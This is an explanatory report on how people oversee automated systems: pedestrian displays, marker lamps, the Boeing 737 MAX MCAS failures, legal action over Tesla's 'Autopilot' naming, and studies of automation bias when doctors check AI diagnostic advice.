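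A display that wrongly signals that the car is giving way can put pedestrians in danger. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people walk across a simulated road 50 times each. The car's display normally lit up when it was giving way. In two trials the display lit up but the car kept going, and the first time this happened, 35 per cent of participants walked into the road. They had learned to trust the light and paid too little attention to the car's speed. Reliable machines are hard to supervise for the same reason, but here the person at risk is outside the car and never agreed to monitor it.

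Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou reviewed the arguments for and against external interfaces in *External Human–Machine Interfaces: Gimmick or Necessity?* (2022). Whether vehicles need them depends partly on how much road users signal to each other now. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters between road users at six places in three European countries, and found that people rarely used gestures, horns or flashing headlights. If pedestrians already judge a car mainly by how it moves, an automated car can show its intentions by braking early and smoothly.

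Pedestrians learn less from a car's movement when it is stopped or crawling. A display could therefore save time at a narrow junction where a human driver might wave someone across. But a message such as "WALK" is an instruction, and the car cannot guarantee that crossing is safe. A van in the next lane may not have stopped. If two people are waiting, each may also think the message is for them. A display of what the car itself is doing, such as "STOPPING", would be safer.

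These findings support prioritising good braking behaviour over intention displays. Visible deceleration is a safer cue because the slowing itself protects the pedestrian, whereas a display can wrongly indicate that the car will stop. There is less evidence for status lamps, but an incorrect lamp is less likely than an incorrect intention display to lead someone into a car's path.

### Whether people would take advantage of the car

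If everyone knows that a car will always give way, some people may stop giving way to it. The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball made this argument in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), using the game of chicken, in which two parties head towards each other and each wants the other to yield. A pedestrian thinking of stepping into the road has to consider that a human driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop, but an automated car removes most of this doubt.

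In a simplified version of the argument, crossing in front of a car is worthwhile for a pedestrian who considers only her own interests if:

*w* > *p* × *h*

Here *w* is the cost of waiting, *p* is the probability that the car fails to stop, and *h* is the harm of being hit. If a pedestrian considers being hit a million times worse than waiting, she crosses only when *p* is below one in a million. She waits for a human driver if one in 10,000 would fail to stop, but steps out in front of an automated car if its probability of failing is one in ten million, and the car has to stop. When enough people reason this way, automated cars move through a busy city very slowly.

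Millard-Ball saw some benefit in this, since it could make city centres better places to walk. Cities could also respond with fences or stricter enforcement against pedestrians, and passengers in a hurry might prefer human drivers.

The probability *p* also depends on distance, which limits how much anyone can exploit the car. At 50 km/h, a car braking hard at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. It will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, however cautious its software is. People who overestimate what automation can do might step out too close, so the lamp could encourage a dangerous mistake even in people who aren't trying to exploit the car.

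Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports a warning from Maxim Vovenko, who commented on NHTSA's proposal, that other drivers might cut in front of an automated vehicle or brake sharply because they expect it to compensate. Volvo had a similar concern in 2016, when it told the Observer that it would leave its first self-driving test cars in London unmarked so that other drivers would not bully them.

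The field evidence so far shows little routine exploitation of self-driving cars. People who encountered the car with the hidden driver mostly treated it normally, and those in the Dutch experiment did not accept smaller gaps when the car carried signs. The Chinese respondents expected to keep their distance. This evidence is inconclusive, because people learn to exploit a cautious car through repeated experience, and a small minority would be enough to cause trouble. If a robotaxi encountered 500 drivers in a day and one in a hundred cut in because of its lamp, it would have to brake for five of them.

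In 2023 activists in San Francisco also deliberately immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They did it in protest rather than to save time, and they needed no lamp to identify the cars. Sensors and company markings already make robotaxis stand out, so a lamp would add little to their risk. The argument that people would exploit the lamp applies more to private cars that otherwise look like any other model, which are also the cars on which police most need it.

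Researchers could test whether other drivers exploit cars marked as self-driving by fitting lamps to half of a fleet of otherwise identical private cars and counting, over several months, how often other drivers cut in front of each group. The optional American standard would make such a trial possible. The concern about exploitation is a good reason to collect this data, but until someone does, it is a weak reason to keep the lamps off the road.

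### Turquoise lamps on cars with driver assistance

Smith, drawing on cars he saw in a Chinese shopping mall, objects that nobody outside a car can rely on turquoise lamps if the car can show them while a human is supposed to be watching the road. His objection applies however other road users behave. He takes no position on whether the lamps are useful, but argues that regulators must protect the colour now if they want the option of using it later.

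Even a small number of cars with misleading lamps could make turquoise lamps an unreliable sign that a car is driving itself. Suppose 1,000 cars on a city's roads have genuine marker lamps, and each uses its automated system for 5 per cent of the time it is driving. About 50 of those lamps are lit at any moment. If another 100 cars have only driver assistance but show decorative turquoise lamps whenever they move, the total rises to 150. The misleading cars would be only one in 11 of the cars with turquoise lamps, but they would make up two-thirds of the lit cars an officer might see, and all of them would need an attentive driver.

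The officer would soon learn to ignore the lamp, and drivers would learn that turquoise lights don't attract police attention. Someone whose car has driver assistance might even believe that its turquoise lights meant it was driving itself, which would cause mode confusion inside the car as well as confusion outside.

NHTSA's proposal would address part of this by requiring marker lamps to turn off whenever someone is expected to monitor the driving. But federal standards mainly govern new vehicles, and an owner can stick a strip of turquoise lights on an old one. Smith therefore wants regulators to watch for the colour on new, imported and retrofitted vehicles. The Chinese survey's recommendations also include enforcement against unauthorised lamps. Enforcement would be fairly easy for officers while genuine lamps are rare, because almost any turquoise light would be worth checking, but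 much harder once thousands of cars display the colour legally.

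## What names, manuals and advertisements tell operators and buyers

Displays and warnings work best when people already know what the system does. Drivers learn this from a product's name, its advertising, a salesperson or the manual, and pilots learn it from manuals and training. In the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the pilots had learned nothing from their manuals or training about the software that was pushing the plane's nose down.

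### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, the engine housings produced extra lift. A pilot could then pull the nose up further with less effort than certification rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the surface that the autopilot had moved at Nagoya.

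MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading was too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS started again if the reading was still high five seconds after she released them. A pilot who undid only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement would be 4 degrees out of trim after four movements.

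The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In Boeing's earlier design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees, and only when it detected high g-forces. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition and extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. One faulty angle-of-attack sensor could then trigger these larger movements.

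#### What Boeing left out

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS would rarely operate and that pilots already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself. It also had a commercial motive, described in a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Pilots instead took a short computer course that did not cover MCAS.

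Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

#### Why the crews could not recover

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began lowering the nose. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who pressed the trim switches more briefly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

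Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser within seconds and switch off its motor. But a runaway stabiliser typically keeps moving, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently. On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the stabiliser from lowering the nose by pulling back on the column, but Boeing had designed MCAS to bypass that protection. The NTSB found in 2019 that when Boeing tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser's movement in a simulator, it left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would cause.

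The same aircraft had the same fault on a flight the day before. That crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and landed safely, but they did not mention switching it off in their report to the airline's engineers.

A Boeing bulletin on 6 November described the symptoms and referred pilots to the runaway stabiliser procedure, but did not name MCAS. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines four days later. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a design change, the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

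On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. This crew did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not manually turn the wheel that moves the stabiliser. They switched the motor back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died. American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust.

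#### What regulators required

Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the absence of MCAS from manuals and training.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. The FAA also required new procedures, simulator training and a working sensor-disagreement alert, which a software error had disabled on most of the fleet.

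Better disclosure would have given the Lion Air crew a reason to suspect MCAS, but it might not have been enough. The Ethiopian crew had Boeing's instructions and still could not regain control, so the FAA was right to require changes to the software as well as the manual.

### One car feature under two names

Car makers usually disclose that a driver-assistance feature exists, but its name and advertising may overstate what it can do. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested this on 90 drivers who had never used Level 2 assistance. All of them drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, but the researchers covered the branding and called the feature either "DriveAssist" or "AutonoDrive".

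Participants also received different training, which was a booklet, a video or a ride with a researcher who demonstrated the feature. The DriveAssist versions emphasised the feature's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive versions emphasised what it could do. The driver in the DriveAssist video rested her hands in her lap, while in the AutonoDrive video she put them behind her head and smiled. Both versions contained the important safety information and no false statements, but the AutonoDrive narrator read the limitations quickly and in a flat voice.

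After training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. Yet the AutonoDrive group expected more of the car in all eight potential collisions the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. They were also more willing to eat or talk on the phone while using the feature. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a freeway.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
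|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the feature does not respond to vehicles beside the car | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take the wheel when the feature stopped without notice | 6% | 23% |
| Thought the name made the feature sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

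Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the time drivers spent with their hands off the wheel shows confidence rather than misuse. The difference in slow takeovers is more worrying, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of branding on response times. The tone of the training also changed with the name, so the experiment cannot isolate the name's effect.

Driving the car did not correct the AutonoDrive group's overconfidence about collisions. The gap between the groups narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident. Before the drive, 27 per cent of them wrongly thought the feature would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high, and afterwards 62 per cent did. They had driven for half an hour on a quiet freeway, where the feature performed well and they had few chances to see its limits.

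### What drivers and owners believe

Surveys suggest that many people take the names literally. AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) found that 40 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. The sample was 1,003 adult drivers, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. AAA grouped the names together, so the result does not show which misled people most.

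The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five driver-assistance systems without telling them who made each one. Eric Teoh published the results in 2020. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the other names. Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as its name.

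In 2022 the IIHS published a survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users.

The differences between the three groups of owners complicate the argument that names mislead drivers. Super Cruise users were the most likely to treat the car as self-driving and ProPILOT users the least likely, even though "Super Cruise" sounds like a better cruise control and "ProPILOT" suggests a pilot. Super Cruise lets people drive hands-free and ProPILOT Assist generally did not, so what a system permits may shape its owners' beliefs more than its name does. The owners also chose their own cars, so the groups may have differed before they bought them. Names probably matter most before a purchase and on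 the first few drives, when people know little else about the system.

### California's case against Tesla

Since 2023, California law has prohibited manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. They must also give buyers a clear description of the feature's functions and limits.

California's best-known case, against Tesla, concerned earlier advertising and relied on older rules against misleading claims. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since May 2021. The site also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then, and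 the DMV found that they still could not in 2025.

Tesla replied that it had told drivers in numerous disclosures to supervise the features. It also contended that "capabilities" referred to what its cars would do after future software updates, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports. Buyers are unlikely to read the word that way, since people normally take a named feature on a price list to mean something the car can already do.

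After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". She proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted her findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

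Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, so it kept its licence to sell. The threat of losing a month's sales in a large market evidently persuaded Tesla to comply, but it came almost five years after the advertisements first appeared.

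### The UK's restricted terms

The UK will ban specific words. Section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government reserve terms, symbols or marks for vehicles that it has authorised as self-driving. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists the eight terms the government chose:

- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
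- drive autonomously
- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving

"Automated" and "autonomous" are restricted only when they describe the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer may still advertise autonomous emergency braking. Terms similar enough to be mistaken for a restricted one are also restricted.

Ministers made the regulations on 1 July 2026. Parliament's period for objecting ended on 17 October with the regulations still law, and they take effect on 7 January 2027, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026).

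A list of restricted words is easy to enforce but also easy to get around, so section 79 creates a broader offence covering any marketing likely to confuse road users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". Courts must assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot do so, which means a company could not defend itself by showing how well its car drives. It could avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions to prevent confusion. Morgan Lewis expects section 79 to come into force on the same day as the restrictions on specific terms.

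The table applies the two sections to marketing for a car with driver assistance only. No court has yet interpreted them.

| Marketing | Likely position from 7 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Contains a restricted term |
| "Autopilot" | Not on the list, but an offence under section 79 if likely to confuse |
| "Autonomous emergency braking" | Allowed if nothing suggests that the whole car drives itself |
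| "DriveAssist", with a photograph of a driver whose hands are behind her head | No restricted term, but the photograph could still confuse |

A name that satisfied California's regulator would therefore probably be illegal in Britain. The British position is stricter for a good reason, since a buyer who hears a friend mention "Full Self-Driving" may never hear the word in brackets.

The maximum penalty for either offence is two years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. Directors and managers can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or their neglect caused it. Prosecutions may be slow. The Competition and Markets Authority could act sooner under general consumer law, which lets it fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

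### China's advertising limits

In April 2025 China's industry ministry met almost 60 representatives of car companies and told them not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". The meeting followed a fatal crash on 29 March, when a Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance on an expressway approached roadworks at 116 km/h. The car warned the driver, who took over, but it hit a concrete barrier seconds later and three students died.

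Smith credits the ministry with repeatedly telling developers not to exaggerate what their systems can do. But he also found driver-assistance cars in showrooms with turquoise lamps, which manufacturers can use to suggest exaggerated abilities even when they are banned from claiming them in words.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Regulators can act on advertising that might mislead people, but a court deciding on damages must determine what caused a particular crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and as he bent down to find it, the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Its occupants, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

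The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepted that McGee was negligent but argued that Tesla shared the blame. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case* reports that he said in his closing argument that even choosing the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people. Jurors also heard past statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about what its cars could do. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to brake for an obstacle.

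Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, entirely. Its lawyers pointed out that the company tells drivers to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel. They also stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

The two sides also disputed the crash data. The car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers, but the plaintiffs said the company had failed to hand over important parts of it. Their own expert recovered data from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not realised the data existed. The dispute may have hurt Tesla's credibility with the jury, and it shows why crash investigators need access to records that the manufacturer does not control.

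On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla must pay. The remaining $42.6 million is Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses.

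Judge Beth Bloom dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim before the trial, and the jury decided whether Tesla had designed the car defectively and failed to warn people of its dangers. The name and Musk's statements helped the plaintiffs explain why a driver might trust the car too much, but the jurors could have reached the same verdict based on the design alone, so it is not a clear ruling on the name.

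#### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August. Hawkins reports in *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict* that the company objected to the jury hearing Musk's statements. If the appeals court agrees, future plaintiffs may find it harder to use an executive's general promises against a company unless they can show that the driver relied on them.

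Tesla's supporters dispute other parts of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct was not bad enough to justify punitive damages, given that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) opposes a legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

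Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. A cap based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

### Whether warnings and manuals are enough

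Tesla made much the same argument to the California DMV and the Florida jury. It said that it tells drivers on the screen and in the manual that they must supervise the car, so a driver who ignores this is at fault whatever the feature is called.

Singer and Jenness's experiment partly supports Tesla. Almost everyone who received the AutonoDrive training still understood that they had to pay attention, despite the flattering name. McGee's crash also supports Tesla, because drivers don't need a manual to know that they shouldn't search the floor for a phone at 62 mph.

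But people can know the rule and still misjudge the risk of breaking it. A driver who believes the car will brake for anything in its path has less reason to watch the road when told to, and may treat the instruction as a legal formality. The AutonoDrive drivers held this kind of belief about collisions, although their training contained the important safety information. McGee's testimony suggests that he did too.

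Drivers also forget written warnings. Singer and Jenness describe a 2015 study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people learned how an adaptive cruise control worked, then used it on ten drives over two months. They tended to forget the limitations they had read about but not encountered. These limitations matter most, because drivers will not expect the system to fail in a way they have never seen. A warning when a limitation becomes relevant would help more than a page in the manual, but only if the car can detect that limitation.

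Buyers don't always get accurate information either. When researchers posed as customers at Boston-area dealers for six car brands, many salespeople described safety features inadequately or wrongly. Demonstrations can cause problems too. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, the drivers who had ridden with a researcher found their training more useful than the others did, but were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds when the feature stopped.

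Warnings are therefore necessary, but they do not undo the effect of a misleading name. NHTSA took a similar view of "Autopilot" in 2024, after an investigation that led Tesla to recall about two million cars over weak driver monitoring. It thought the name suggested that drivers were not in control, and noted that other manufacturers used words such as "assist".

It is much less certain that changing a name prevents crashes. None of these experiments or surveys measured crash rates, and drivers who already own the car may keep their old habits and go on using the old name. Still, a more modest name costs little compared with new sensors and could help a manufacturer keep its customers' trust. In a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, people who had read an exaggerated description of a cruise control system trusted it less with each drive, and ended up trusting it less than people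 who had known its limits from the start.

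## How people check AI advice in medicine

A radiologist who reads scans with AI help seems to have an easier job than a driver who supervises an automated car. The software only advises, so no diagnosis goes out unless she acts. She usually has minutes to decide, and she can reject the advice without struggling against a control.

AI advice is hard for a radiologist to check because it often arrives before she has formed her own view. Once the software has marked a spot on the scan, she looks there first and judges the rest of the image with that mark in mind. She still signs the report, but because of automation bias she may have checked the scan less thoroughly than her signature implies.

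### How much a human check adds

Suppose an AI system advises on 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reader who catches 80 per cent of those errors misses 10. If seeing the advice makes her less critical and she catches only 40 per cent, she misses 30.

She will also reject some good advice. If she wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 19 errors. The total is then 29 with the higher catch rate and 49 with the lower one, only one fewer than the 50 errors the AI would have made alone.

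It is tempting to treat the AI and the reader as independent safeguards and multiply their error rates. If each errs in 5 per cent of cases, this predicts only 2.5 shared errors in 1,000. The correct calculation is:

P(error gets through) = P(AI wrong) × P(reader accepts the output, given that the AI is wrong)

The last term is usually much higher than the reader's ordinary error rate, because the advice influences her and because cases that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for people.

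Cases that an AI gets wrong can also be hard for the pathologists checking it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that compared 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses by pathologists with unaided diagnoses. The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted cases, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. The unaided diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of the 93, so the AI had turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times. The figures imply that unaided pathologists were wrong about 17 per cent of the time overall but at least two-thirds of the time when the AI was wrong, so they were a weak safeguard in those cases even before they saw its advice.

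### Experiments with wrong advice

To measure the influence of the advice itself, researchers deliberately give people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

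The last column of the table applies the results to the 50 AI errors in the example above.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Errors let through out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 40 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 38 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 27 |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI was also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, far more often than a hospital should tolerate. The study could therefore overstate or understate how well radiologists catch wrong suggestions in practice. Seeing frequent errors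 gave them more reason to be suspicious than users of a reliable product have, but they may also have been less careful because no patient could be harmed.

Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans. When the AI marked aneurysms that did not exist, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable with or without the false marks. The study had only 30 readings for each level of experience, so it does not outweigh the mammography result, but it suggests that experts resist some kinds of wrong advice better than others.

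Doctors can also go wrong when the software flags nothing. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists assessed mammograms without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. With AI they missed 39 cancers that they had found unaided, and found 16 that they had missed. The share of cancers they detected fell from 81 to 75 per cent, but the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67 to 86 per cent. The AI therefore made them less likely to judge a mammogram suspicious, whether or not there was a cancer. Half of the women in the study had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and this may have affected how readily the radiologists judged a mammogram suspicious.

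People are susceptible to advice whether or not it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who labelled some human-written advice as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. A colleague's second opinion therefore carries a similar risk, but an AI system can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals at once.

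### Ways of presenting advice

Designers have proposed several ways to keep human checks of AI advice effective. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on prepared cases, and only routing has strong results from routine care.

| Remedy | How it could help | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the output | The reader can see when the reasoning is poor | Laboratory: little or no benefit beyond the advice itself |
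| Judgement before advice | The reader has her own view to compare with the output | Laboratory: people still switch from right answers to wrong ones |
| Advice on demand | The reader thinks for herself until she wants help | Laboratory: little benefit in one trial |
| Confidence scores | The reader looks harder at doubtful outputs | Laboratory: wrong outputs still did harm when people saw a score |
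| Withholding doubtful outputs | The reader never sees the advice most likely to mislead her | Laboratory: fewer unnecessary treatments than with wrong advice, but no fewer missed ones |
| Routing cases by risk | Readers spend more time on the cases that need it | Routine screening: more cancers found with less reading |

#### Explanations

Explaining the software's output seems an obvious way to help doctors catch its errors, since a doctor who can see that it relied on something irrelevant should reject its advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 clinicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. According to Physician's Weekly, each clinician assessed two cases without AI and six with it. The researchers had deliberately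 biased the model in three of those six.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions. Explanations based on the patient's images did not restore the lost accuracy, even though some clearly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

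If a proportion *q* of a hospital's cases receives biased predictions, the average gain disappears when:

4.4 × (1 − *q*) = 11.3 × *q*

This gives a *q* of about 28 per cent, below which AI help would still improve average accuracy. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy could therefore miss serious harm to a smaller group of patients for whom the model was consistently wrong.

Other studies also found that explanations added little. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI suggestions significantly changed their prescriptions, but suggestions with a simple explanation had no more influence than suggestions alone. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict whether the explanations had affected their choices, so users' opinions are a poor test of such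 a feature. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with AI and 88.5 per cent when the AI also highlighted parts of the image. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that a highlighted area shows where the model found its evidence but not why that evidence matters. The doctor still has to work out whether the model had a good reason to rely on that area, and automation bias leads people to skip this step. Fluent explanations from language models may make people even more likely to skip it, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped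 less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased lists markedly reduced the benefit, and longer reasoning by the model did not restore it.

#### Judgement before advice

A doctor who records her own diagnosis before seeing the software's output has examined the case herself, but she can still abandon a correct judgement afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent. In 560 assessments, the AI's estimates led the experts to correct 29 wrong judgements and abandon 38 correct ones.

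In 38 assessments, about 7 per cent of the total, experts changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing wrong AI advice. The rate must be higher among cases in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, since this error can occur only in those cases. Time pressure made the experts' estimates less accurate but did not make this error more common. These numbers cannot show whether judging first prevented other errors, because that would require a comparison with people who saw the advice at the start.

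Recording the doctor's initial judgement also lets a hospital count how often advice improves a diagnosis and how often it makes one worse. But it takes time, because the doctor must complete her own assessment even when the case is easy and the software is right.

#### Advice on demand

Software can also withhold its advice until the doctor asks for it. This keeps the advice from influencing her first impression, but it relies on her knowing when she needs help, and a doctor who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask.

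*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for those with conventional resources only, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests larger benefits when doctors are also trained to use AI. Neither result shows whether doctors make fewer errors when they request advice than when it appears automatically.

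#### Confidence scores

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested after the mammography experiment that AI systems show the probability of each output. As with an uncertainty display in a car, showing this probability helps only if the system is usually less confident when it is wrong.

Suppose 40 of the 50 errors in the earlier example are among the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence scores. A reader who catches 80 per cent of the errors in that group and 40 per cent of the rest misses 8 + 6 = 14, compared with 30 if she catches 40 per cent throughout. If the errors are spread evenly across all outputs, only 10 are in that group, and she misses 2 + 24 = 26. The confidence score then helps little, even if the screen displays it clearly.

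An experiment by Jabbour's group suggests that showing a score is not enough to protect clinicians from wrong AI predictions. The software gave each possible diagnosis a number from 0 to 100, on a coloured bar running from "unlikely" to "likely". Clinicians' accuracy still fell when the predictions were wrong. No comparison group saw the same predictions without scores, so the scores may have prevented some errors.

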